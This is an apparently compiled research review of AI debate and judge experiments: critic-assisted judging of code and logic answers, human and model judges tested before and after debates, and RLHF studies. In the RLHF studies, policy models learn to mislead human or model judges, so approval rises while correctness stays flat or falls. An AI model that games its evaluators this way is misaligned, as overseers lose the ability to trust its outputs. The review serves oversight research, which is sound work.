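| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 | 84% → 88% | 38% → 43% |

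Elasky and colleagues report that, in the three successful pairings, wrong approvals fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points as a share of all answers. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the judge approves, fell by 23 to 28 points. The judges still approved nearly all the right answers, so the critic had helped them tell right from wrong, not just made them stricter. In the last pairing, the judge approved a few more right and wrong answers and was no better at telling them apart than before.

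The estimated gains on the logic puzzles are imprecise because there were only 120 puzzles. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 23 points for Gemini and from 6 to 26 for Opus. Gemini's comparison also does not hold the answers completely fixed, because some of them differed between its consultancy and debate arms. The two null results do not rule out a small benefit. Elasky and colleagues estimate that they could have missed an improvement of up to three to five points.

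Whether the critic mainly prevents wrong approvals also depends on the baseline. When Opus 4.5 read only the answer, it approved about 65% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. When it also read the critic's opening, it approved 99% and 49%. The critic led it to accept many right answers that it could not have found itself, along with a few more wrong ones. Wrong approvals fell only relative to consultancy, where the proposer's speeches had raised them to 70%.

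### Instructions, a second consultant and rebuttals

About half of the gain in the first pairing depended on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to work through an example, to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to reject a solution only if it could show an input on which it failed, and to lean towards approval when in doubt. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while its debate score barely changed. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3, and they treat the smaller figure as the more reliable estimate.

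They suspect that the original instructions made the judge reject correct solutions, but the judge's error counts don't fit this explanation well. In consultancy, it wrongly rejected only 3.5% of all answers. Correcting all of those mistakes would have raised its macro-F1 to about 0.73, short of the 0.77 it reached under the simpler instructions. It must therefore also have approved fewer wrong answers under the simpler instructions, which makes sense because two of the deleted passages had encouraged approval.

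The same change lowered every score for the gpt-oss-20B judge by 2 to 7 points. Part of the loss came from verdicts in an unreadable format, apparently because the deleted text had also helped this model format its output. Debate still gave the judge no advantage over consultancy.

A debate also uses more computation than a consultancy, so the researchers tested whether a second consultant would help as much as a critic. Two copies of the proposer's model each wrote and defended a solution, and the judge labelled both. With Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points, which could easily be chance. With Qwen3-4B it fell by 5.6 points. Only the Qwen3.5-35B result helps show whether extra computation explains the gain from debate, because debate produced no gain with Qwen3-4B. The second consultant also wrote a new solution instead of reviewing the first, so the comparison does not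 show how much a second review would have helped. The researchers did not run this test on the logic puzzles.

Removing the speeches and leaving only the critic's opening made no measurable difference in the successful pairings. The judge gave the same verdict either way on 94% to 99% of the problems. Elasky and colleagues estimate that judging all the code problems with the larger Qwen models costs $21 with only the critic's opening and $58 with the full debate, so the shorter version is the obvious choice for labelling.

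However, later speeches had little chance to help, because neither participant could change its position after the start. A critic that approved a solution and then found a fault still had to argue that the solution was correct. A rebuttal round in which the critic could withdraw its approval might be more useful. Elasky and colleagues also leave open whether the speeches would be useful in training.

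### Where the extra accuracy came from

The critic's own verdicts provide an assistant-alone baseline. The table gives macro-F1 scores, calculated partly from the published error counts.

| Pairing | Judge with the answer only | Critic alone | Judge with the critic's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, logic | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
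| Opus 4.6 / 4.5, logic | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

In the three successful pairings, the critic scored 12 to 20 points higher than the judge had with the answer alone, and judges who saw the critic finished within about three points of its score. Their gains were close to what they would have gained by copying the critic. Someone who wanted only accurate labels could have used the critic's verdicts without a judge.

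In the two failing pairings, the critic didn't help because the judge was already about as good at recognising correct solutions. Elasky and colleagues describe the difference between critic and judge as slightly negative for the gpt-oss models, although their error counts put the critic about six points behind. Every critic was better at recognising correct solutions than at producing them, but that alone wasn't enough to help.

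A further experiment makes the imported ability easier to see. Elasky and colleagues gave the stored debates from the larger Qwen pairing to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, which had also served as the critic. They ran both judges with the original and the simpler instructions.

| Judge and instructions | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
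| 35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| 122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

Without a critic, the score depends heavily on the judge and its instructions. With the critic's opening, the score is between 0.846 and 0.847 in all four rows, about a point below the critic's own 0.856. If the judges were adding much themselves, the stronger one should have scored higher. Because the score with a critic stays nearly constant, the critic's benefit shrinks as judges improve. With the 122B judge and the simpler instructions, debate was only 1.9 points better than consultancy, and this difference could have been due to chance.

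The 122B model scored 0.86 as a critic but only about 0.80 as a judge reading the answer alone, although both roles required it to decide whether the same solution was correct. Some of the critic's advantage therefore comes from its instructions rather than from greater ability. A developer might get part of the benefit of a critic by giving the judge better instructions.

### How often the judges checked

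Two classifiers with the same score can make different mistakes, so a matching score does not prove the judge copied. Elasky and colleagues think the successful judges treated the critic's objections as claims to check. To measure this, they had Claude Opus read the judges' written verdicts and record, among other things, whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the code on an input, looking for a counterexample or deriving the puzzle's rule from the examples.

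In the successful pairings, the judge had done its own work in 78% to 100% of its correct verdicts. In the failing pairings, this share fell when a critic was present. For gpt-oss-20B, it was 67% with the answer alone and 82% in consultancy, but 16% with the critic's opening and 31% in the full debate. For Qwen3-4B, the shares in the same four conditions were 61%, 67%, 25% and 53%. The samples for the code problems had only 51 to 89 verdicts each, but the drop for gpt-oss-20B is far too large to be due to chance.

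These rates cover only correct verdicts. Since the critics were usually right, most of these verdicts would have been correct even if the judge had copied the critic. A judge that works through an example and then agrees with the critic counts as checking, whether or not the example affected its decision. To find out whether checking protects against a bad critic, the researchers would have to count the judge's successes and failures on answers where the critic was wrong.

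Frequent checking also didn't guarantee good judgement. When Qwen3.5-35B saw only the answer, it did its own work in 94% of its correct verdicts, yet it approved 64% of the wrong answers. It often checked the easy cases. In one verdict it worked through the examples in the problem statement, ticked off several properties of the code and approved a faulty solution without trying any input that might have exposed the fault. Since this judge already checked nearly always, a critic may have changed what it checked rather than how often.

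The falling rates in the failing pairings are also hard to interpret. If gpt-oss-20B had stopped reasoning independently and accepted the critic's verdict, its score should have dropped from 0.79 to the critic's 0.73. It dropped only to 0.77 with the critic's opening and was 0.79 in the full debate, so it was apparently still using something other than the critic's verdict. The reviewing model could score only what the judge had written down, and no human checked its ratings. The judge may also have had little to check, because in the one gpt-oss debate the paper prints in full, the critic's opening is the single word "disagree".

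### Three debates in full

The paper prints three complete debates, two as examples of success and one of failure. All three contain a wrong solution, and in each the judge overruled the critic.

In the first success, Qwen3.5-122B had to build a tree with a given number of points and a given total of its subtree sizes. Its solution accepted some totals that no tree can have. According to the paper's summary, the critic pointed out the correct minimum, but its official verdict in the full debate was that the solution had no bugs. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, tried an input of three points and a total of three, found that the program returned a tree with a total of five, and rejected the solution.

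However, the judge may have had a clue from the critic's private reasoning, which is included in the debate record. There, the critic worked out the correct minimum, noticed that the program used a lower one, and decided to keep defending the solution because its instructions required it to. In its next speech, the proposer replied to concerns about the minimum that the critic never raised in its finished speech, which suggests that the other models could read the reasoning.

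The other success was on a logic puzzle. The critic noticed that the proposer had copied the input grid into two corners of its predicted grid, decided that this was probably fine, and approved the prediction. The judge, Opus 4.5, used that observation to check the prediction against the worked examples, found only one copy in each example, and rejected the prediction.

In the failure, gpt-oss-120B's program was wrong, and the critic correctly rejected it but misdescribed the code. The critic claimed that the program multiplied its input by four, when it actually multiplied the next power of two by four. According to the paper's summary, the judge invented a special case for an input of zero, but the program in the full record does contain that special case. The judge checked the critic's objections and correctly found that they did not apply, but then accepted the proposer's formula without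 checking it and approved a program that fails the hidden tests.

A judge that copied the critic would therefore have got both successes wrong and the failure right. These debates show that at least some judges could use a critic's observations without accepting its conclusion, which is closer to good judgement than one would infer from the matching scores. Because Elasky and colleagues chose them as illustrations, the debates do not show how often judges overrule critics.

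Overruling can also do harm. In another debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly described a working program, but the Qwen3.5-35B judge rejected it because of a bug that did not exist. The line directly above the supposed bug prevented it. Elasky and colleagues found several such cases and think the instruction to find a failing input made the judge more likely to invent one.

### Two conditions that always occurred together

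Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it classifies answers better than the judge does when seeing the answer alone, and the judge checks the critic's claims. Three of their pairings met both conditions and two met neither. Because none met only one, the experiment can't show whether both conditions are necessary or one would be enough.

Other explanations also fit the five pairings. Both logic pairings succeeded, and both failures were on code. The successful pairings also involved the more capable models. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal put more weight on this difference in capability and describe a threshold of ability that the judge has to reach. The solve rates do not show such a threshold, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of its puzzles and benefited, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its problems and did not. But the puzzles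 are much harder, so these rates cannot be compared as measures of general ability. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that their two conditions are themselves aspects of a model's ability and that five pairings cannot separate them from the rest.

The two conditions should also give different results when the critic and the judge are equally accurate. Suppose each is wrong on 20 out of 100 answers, but on different ones. A judge who copies the critic will still be wrong on 20. A judge who recognises a sound objection could correct many of her own mistakes without adopting the critic's, and so do better than either alone. A critic therefore has to be more accurate than the judge to help one who copies it, but it can help one who checks its objections if it catches mistakes she misses.

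The closest experiment to this test paired the 122B judge with a critic built from the same model. The judge gained 4.6 points from the critic's opening but did not exceed the critic's score. This is consistent with the judge copying the critic, but two copies of one model probably miss the same faults, so even a careful judge would have little to gain.

Stored answers make a better test fairly easy to run. Researchers could give gpt-oss-20B, which rarely checked when a critic was present, objections from a much better critic. If its score rose to match, checking would not be necessary. They could also give Opus 4.5, which nearly always checked, objections from a critic no more accurate than itself. If it still improved, the critic would not need to be the better classifier.

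### The missing number

The most direct evidence would be the judge's accuracy on the answers the critic got wrong. Elasky and colleagues report the error rates of judges and critics separately, but not how often a judge and its critic were wrong about the same answer.

In the larger Qwen pairing, the critic was wrong on about 104 of the 976 problems, and the judge was wrong on about 110 after reading the critic's opening. The splits in this table are hypothetical, but all are compatible with these totals.

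| What the judge does | Accuracy when the critic is right (872 answers) | Accuracy when the critic is wrong (104 answers) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies nearly every verdict | 99% | 1% | 89% |
| Catches half of the critic's mistakes | 93% | 50% | 89% |
| Catches most of the critic's mistakes | 90% | 75% | 89% |

All three judges have the same overall accuracy with this critic. If the critic were wrong on half of the answers and the rates in the table stayed the same, the first judge's accuracy would fall to 50%, while the third's would still be about 83%.

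As with open debate, researchers would need to compare the number with the judge's unaided accuracy, because answers that fool a critic are probably hard for the judge too. The answer-only arm already contains the judge's unaided verdicts on the same solutions, so researchers could also count how often a bad critique made the judge abandon a correct verdict and how often a good one corrected a wrong verdict.

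Elasky and colleagues say their released files include the outputs of every round, so this calculation should not require new debates. It would tell us most about the code problems, because on the logic puzzles the critic was wrong only about 11 times with Gemini and 26 times with Opus, too few for a reliable estimate. For those pairings, researchers would probably have to write deliberately misleading critiques, which would also show how the judges cope with a critic trying to deceive them.

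## Judges tested before and after a debate

A judge who knows the answer before a debate will usually still know it afterwards, and researchers who record only her final verdict will count this as a success for the debate. A separate group of unaided judges shows how many right answers to expect without a debate, but not whose minds the debate changed. Two teams have therefore asked each judge for an answer both before and after the debate, as Recchia and colleagues did with a chat assistant.

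### Corrections and new errors

Each judge answers twice, so four outcomes are possible for each judge. Suppose 100 judges use protocol A and another 100 use protocol B. In both groups, 50 judges start with the right answer and 60 end with it.

| | Right after A | Wrong after A | Right after B | Wrong after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 48 | 2 | 20 | 30 |
| Wrong before | 12 | 38 | 40 | 10 |

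Under Protocol A, 12 judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and 2 switched from right to wrong. Under Protocol B, 40 switched to the right answer and 30 to a wrong one, so most of the judges in that group changed their answers. Final accuracy was 60% in both groups.

*McNemar's test* checks whether such a gain could be luck. It leaves out everyone who gave the same answer twice (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*). If the protocol has no net effect, each change is equally likely to be a correction or a new error, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 happens about 1.3% of the time in 14 tosses, and one at least as uneven as 40 to 30 happens about 28% of the time in 70 tosses. The same ten-point gain is good evidence for protocol A and weak evidence for protocol B. Fagerland and colleagues found this version,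 the exact test, too cautious and recommend counting only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers the first figure to 0.7%.

### A hundred claims about science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people and eight language models as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of claims on ten topics, such as supersonic aircraft, images of black holes and mirror-image molecules. In one pair, the true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false claim is that it funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable.

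Each topic also has a true and a false general statement. In this case, the true one is that people have built supersonic aircraft, and the false one is that nobody has built a reliable one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate the specific claims over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. They may not concede, and each must reason from the general statement that fits its claim. The debater with the false claim therefore has to deny that working supersonic airliners existed, while its opponent can cite Concorde.

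Carro and colleagues recruited human judges online and told them not to look anything up. Each judge first chose between the two general statements, and the researchers call this choice the judge's *general prior belief*, or GPB. They call judges with the true belief "grounded" and those with the false one "erroneous", and they randomly dropped some responses where one group was too large. Each judge then chose between the specific claims, read one debate and chose again. In the consultancy arm, judges instead questioned a consultant with an assigned claim.

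### Debate protected right answers

The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| | Right after debate | Wrong after debate | Right after consultancy | Wrong after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 34 | 4 | 23 | 18 |
| Wrong before | 19 | 35 | 16 | 23 |

With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (McNemar's test, p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). With consultancy, it went from 51.25% to 48.75% (p = 1.0). Consultancy still raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

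Debate corrected 35% of the people who started out wrong, compared with 41% for consultancy. But only 11% of those who started out right changed to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 44% after a consultancy. As in the story experiments, a consultant arguing for the false claim has no opponent to correct it, and assigning sides makes such consultants unusually common.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports a similar pattern in 448 debates and 448 consultancies about COVID-19, with 68 judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Among judges who were initially very confident and right, 13% ended up wrong after a debate and 27% after a consultancy. Correction rates did not differ significantly between the protocols.

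In the same data, when a single consultant argued against people's first answer, 75% of those who had been wrong switched to the correct answer, and 51% of those who had been right switched to the wrong one. People could tell true arguments from false ones to some extent, but many changed their answer either way.

### Regression to the mean

A group that scores unusually low by chance will probably score closer to average the next time, even if nothing happens in between. This is called *regression to the mean*. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that people can easily mistake it for the effect of a programme when there is no equivalent comparison group. The problem would be worst in an experiment that selected only judges with wrong answers, because their accuracy would start at zero and could only go up.

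Carro and colleagues did not select judges this way. They balanced the groups by general belief, but accuracy depends on the specific claim. The debate group still started unusually low, at 41.3%, while guessing would give 50% and the other four groups of people started between 50% and 52%. The erroneous judges account for most of the difference. Only 20% of those in the debate group started with the right specific claim, compared with 30% to 38% in the other groups. Accuracy among the debate group's erroneous judges then rose to 44%, and part of that rise would probably have happened without a debate.

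The consultancy arm only partly controls for this. Its participants also answered twice, so their scores would show any general improvement on a second try. But they started at 51%, so they had no unusually low score to recover from. The paper also describes random assignment to claims but not to protocols. Average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate, and consultancy participants had to write questions while debate participants only read. A better control would be a group that started as low as the debate group and read an unrelated text between its two answers.

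*The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that when one group starts low by chance, comparing gains overstates the benefit and comparing final scores understates it. In this study, debate leads consultancy by 19 points on gains and 9 points on final scores. Clifton and Clifton recommend adjusting for the starting score. Their paper covers continuous measurements, but the table allows a rough version of the adjustment for right and wrong answers. If half of each group had started right and the rates of correction and new error had stayed the same, accuracy would have been about 62% after debate and 49% after consultancy. With so few people, the true difference could be anywhere from roughly zero to 27 points.

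Regression probably doesn't explain the whole gain from debate. If people had switched answers at random, those who started right and those who started wrong would have switched about equally often. Instead, those who started wrong switched 35% of the time, compared with 11% for those who started right. Random switching would produce a difference that large in only about one in a hundred experiments.

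Two other groups provide stronger evidence. Their members also answered, read a debate alone and answered again before going on to discuss it. Across these two groups and the first debate group, 324 people in all, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 corrections and 25 new errors. They started close to 50%, so there was little room for regression. The combined gain of ten points is probably a better estimate than the 16 points from the first group alone. But no group in the study read the facts without the debate, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the arguments.

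### Discussion, voting and a different question

The people in the discussion groups answered a third time at the end, so we can separate the effect of the discussion from that of the debate. In one version, two to four people talked for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy had risen from 52% to 63% after the debate (p = 0.118) and was 62% after the discussion, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In the other version, one person talked with two language models that argued for opposite claims. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the discussion, and neither change was significant.

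Carro and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if people had voted in groups of three. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains were significant (p = 0.028), but they come from the same people as the other debate results, so they don't confirm the effect independently.

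Another 89 people read a debate on one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic without help. This comes close to testing whether the judges themselves improved. Their accuracy was 50.6% on the first claim and 58.4% on the second, and the second figure was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, because this group ended with about the same accuracy as the people who judged the claim they had read about. But the data are compatible with a difference between the groups of 13 to 15 points in either direction. Even a clear gain might only mean that people had learned a useful fact. Someone who learns that supersonic airliners existed can answer several questions about them without being any better at judging arguments.

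### Models that started with the right answer

When the models were not assigned a belief, they answered most questions correctly before the debate. The table compares the five commercial models with the people in the first debate group. The counts are again calculated from the published percentages, and the p-values are corrected for multiple tests.

| Judge | Accuracy before and after debate | p | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
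|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6% | 0.028 | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% → 90.40% | 0.044 | 2 of 168 (1%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% → 78.95% | 0.068 | 17 of 162 (10%) | 5 of 28 (18%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% → 95.96% | 0.16 | 0 of 184 (0%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% → 91.33% | 1.0 | 11 of 180 (6%) | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% → 84.85% | 1.0 | 11 of 171 (6%) | 8 of 27 (30%) |

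The title of the study makes the models look worse than they were. Three of the five corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than people did, but they had few wrong answers to correct. If A is accuracy before the debate, *e* the share of right answers lost and *c* the share of wrong answers corrected, then

accuracy after = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)c

At the human group's rates, a judge's accuracy would rise only if it started below about 77%. A judge who responded to the debate exactly as those people did but started at 85% would fall to 81%. Claude Sonnet 4 lost right answers at almost the same rate as people. It corrected fewer of its wrong answers, but it had only 28 to correct. Its accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041).

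The models' p-values also call for some caution. Each model judged about 100 debates in two orders, so GPT-5.2's 13 corrections could come from as few as seven claims. No outside experts checked the claims, and a few faulty labels would matter a lot when a model has only 30 wrong answers. The instructions may also have lowered some scores. The final-verdict prompt instructs the model to rely only on its earlier belief and the arguments, not on general knowledge, whereas people could use whatever they already knew.

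Three small open models were less accurate after debate, though only Gemma 3 4B's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was statistically significant. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true side came first and 27.3% when it came second, compared with 83.3% and 42.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the loss therefore came from favouring whichever side they read first.

### Beliefs assigned by instruction

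The researchers brought the models' starting accuracy down to about 50% by telling half the judges to believe the true general statement (their GPB) and half to believe the false one. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1% (p < 0.001) and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9% (p = 0.022), while Claude Sonnet 4's went from 52.3% to 50.8%.

The debate pushed GPT-5.2 further towards whatever the researchers had told it to believe. Its accuracy rose from 86.4% to 99.5% when that belief was true and fell from 16.7% to 5.6% when it was false. These effects almost cancelled out, so its overall accuracy rose only from 51.5% to 52.5%.

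The instructions told the models to answer "authentically" from the assigned perspective, but also allowed them to change their verdict for sufficiently strong reasons. A model that kept rejecting the truth may have been playing its role rather than clinging to a false belief as a person might. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may have seemed contradictory and that some of the results may reflect how models handle conflicting instructions.

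Assigned beliefs also shaped the discussions between models. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022), mainly because panels with a correct majority gave up the right answer. In panels of seven that mixed different models and demographic profiles, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). Because the models and the profiles changed together, it isn't clear which helped.

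### Models as stand-ins for people

People and models judged the same claims, but most people had to decide about something unfamiliar, while the models mostly had to keep an answer they already knew or act out a belief they had been given. The study therefore can't show whether people benefit more from debate because they are people or because they started with less knowledge. A fairer comparison would use claims that the models get wrong about half the time without any instructions.

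Even when people and models have the same accuracy, they can reach different verdicts. In the COVID-19 study, people were right after 70.1% of the debates and GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of the same debates. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that they agreed on only 67.9% of the verdicts. Two judges with these accuracies whose mistakes were unrelated would agree 58% of the time. After consultancy, people and GPT-4o agreed on 52.2% of the verdicts. Giving the model a person's demographic profile and beliefs raised agreement after consultancy to 64.7%, but didn't raise it after debates.

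A model judge may therefore be good enough for roughly estimating how accurate people would be after a debate, but it is much less useful for identifying which false arguments would fool them. Researchers who use models because human judges are too expensive could have people judge a random sample of the same debates, then compare the human and model judges on corrections and new errors as well as total scores.

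## When the judged model is trained during the experiment

Most of the judges so far assessed answers from models that had not been trained on their verdicts. In practice, developers want to use verdicts as rewards, so the policy model changes in response to the judge. Researchers usually leave this training out because it removes the advantage of fixed answers. During training, the share of correct answers (π) and the judge's approval rates for right and wrong answers (T and F) can all change at once.

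Suppose the judge's approval rate rises from 60% to 74% during training. The model may be giving more right answers. If the judge is also learning, she may now recognise right answers that she used to reject. Or the answers may have become more convincing without becoming more correct. We can't distinguish these cases from the approval rate alone.

### More approval, no more right answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured approval, correctness and false acceptance before and after training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a *reward model* to predict people's ratings, then train the policy model to score well on it. In this study, one policy model answered two-choice questions about the QuALITY stories and argued for its choice, while another wrote programs. For the stories, the researchers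 tried a general reward model, trained on ratings of chatbots, and a task-specific one, trained on verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected. Programs earned a reward for passing the two easiest test cases, a rule that roughly imitated how people checked code in a pilot.

The human judges took no part in the training. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes per question and could look at the story, while ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it. For each task, they judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions, without knowing which version had produced them. Nobody saw the same question twice.

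| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues report that correctness barely improved, and that with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points. The share of answers that are both right and approved equals half of (approval − error rate + correctness), where the error rate is the judges'. With the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points and the error rate by 7.4, so this share rose by half of (9.4 − 7.4 − 1.8), or 0.1 points. The judges therefore approved about nine more answers per hundred after training, and nearly all of the additional ones were wrong.

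In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model's answers became harder to judge after training. The researchers write that their judges became worse at evaluation, but the judges came from the same pool before and after, and they spent about as much time on the new answers as on the old ones. False acceptance rose, and the researchers calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase can't come from training having removed the mistakes on easy questions. They also trained models directly on correctness, which gave more right answers, and false acceptance rose much less for them.

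There is some doubt about how much of this would happen in ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found that the training runs had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) to 482. The reward models were not given the story. The policy model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it. Training had little chance of making the answers more correct, but it could still make them more convincing.

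Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose with the reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy was much lower but didn't fall during training as it had in the original study, so the missing text can't fully explain the original fall. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or the other two settings. In their reply, the original researchers say that such cuts are common in training, and that they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it.

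The human verdicts are still good evidence that approval can rise when correctness doesn't, but weak evidence about how often this happens when the model and the reward model have the information they need.

### A frozen judge and a changing model

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policy models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. A judge model read each solution without the official answer, and its confidence that the solution was correct became the reward. Wang tested 12 pairings of policy model and judge, with two to four runs of each. The judge's weights and instructions never changed, so any increase in approval had to come from changes in the answers.

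The table shows five of the pairings, before training and after 150 steps, on 200 problems that the models hadn't trained on.

| Judge | Policy model | Answers correct | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
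| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |

Mean accuracy never rose by more than 3.7 points in any pairing. That is about one standard error with 200 problems, so the experiment doesn't exclude small gains. The largest gain in a single run was 8.5 points. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. In the third row, the judge eventually accepted 91% of the answers when only 25% were correct, so at least 66 of every 91 accepted answers were wrong.

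Wang also ran the same training with correctness as the reward. The larger policy model gained 5.4 points, which suggests that the judge's verdicts had kept it from improving before. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, which could be chance. It may have been unable to learn much from any reward in 150 steps, so it's unclear whether the judge caused its earlier lack of improvement. In several pairings, though, the judge did reward it for getting worse.

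Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern when models trained on their own verdicts. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%. Both studies used small models on school mathematics, and Zhou's models had to answer with little reasoning, so the size of the effect may differ considerably in the systems developers train today.

### Two ways to measure accuracy

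Wang could have reported large gains in accuracy by measuring it on the answers generated during training. Accuracy on those answers rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, but the figures in the table come from answers generated by greedy decoding. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *greedy* decoding it always takes the most likely one, and in *sampling* it draws one at random according to the probabilities. Training uses sampling because it requires comparing several different attempts at the same problem.

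To find the cause, Wang tested saved models from step 50 on the same 200 problems, using both sampling and greedy decoding. With the 3B judge, the larger policy model's accuracy had risen by 23.2 points with sampling but only 3.5 points with greedy decoding, and the 3.5-point gain could be due to chance. The smaller model's gains were 12.9 points with sampling and 0.4 points with greedy decoding.

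The models had mostly become more consistent. Before training, the larger model solved 58% of the problems in this test with greedy decoding, but only 49% of its sampled answers on those same problems were right. After 50 steps, 79% were right. A model can therefore gain many points of sampled accuracy without solving any new problem, by giving its most likely answer more often. Wang calls this *sharpening*. Sharpening also happened in the first 50 steps when correctness was the reward, so an early rise in sampled accuracy doesn't show that the judge's verdicts are accurate.

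Sharpening can still be useful, because users of a product that samples its answers will get more right ones. But a researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned to solve more problems should also measure greedy accuracy, using the same problems and decoding before and after training. Greedy accuracy can also miss improvements. On problems that the larger model's greedy answers got wrong, the share of right sampled answers rose from 12% to 22%.

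Training can also make the labels wrong. Wang's original scoring program required a particular symbol before the final number, and some models stopped writing it. In two runs, strict scoring would have put accuracy at 1% and 6%, although accuracy hadn't fallen under a more lenient rule that took the last number when the symbol was missing. The lenient rule made mistakes too: of 300 answers that it had marked wrong and the judge had accepted, 17 were right. Researchers therefore have to keep checking the labels as the model changes, rather than just once as they can with stored answers.

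### Crossing old and new answers with old and new judges

Freezing the judge works only if researchers aren't trying to improve it. When the judge and the policy model both change, researchers can save the policy model before and after training, have each version answer the same questions, and show both sets of answers to the old judge and the new one. They then compare every verdict with the ground truth. This extends the stored-debates design to a case where the share of right answers also changes.

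All the numbers in this example are invented. They describe the experiment in which approval rose from 60% to 74%.

| | Old answers (50% correct) | New answers (60% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | Approves 80% of right and 40% of wrong answers | Approves 90% of right and 70% of wrong answers |
| New judge | Approves 80% of right and 20% of wrong answers | Approves 90% of right and 50% of wrong answers |

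The new judge is better than the old one on the same answers. Its discrimination, T − F, is 0.60 against the old judge's 0.40 on the old answers, and 0.40 against 0.20 on the new ones. The new answers are also harder to judge, which lowers each judge's discrimination by 0.20. An ordinary before-and-after comparison shows no change because it uses only the old judge's verdicts on old answers and the new judge's verdicts on new ones, and discrimination is 0.40 in both.

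We can split the change in approval in the same way. With the old judge, approval would have risen by 22 points, from 60% to 82%. Applying Kitagawa's midpoint formula to π, T and F attributes 3 of these points to the larger share of right answers, 5.5 to right answers becoming more convincing and 13.5 to wrong answers becoming more convincing. Replacing the old judge with the new one then lowers approval by 8 points, to 74%. So approval rose by 14 points overall, and the increase in right answers explains only a small part of that.

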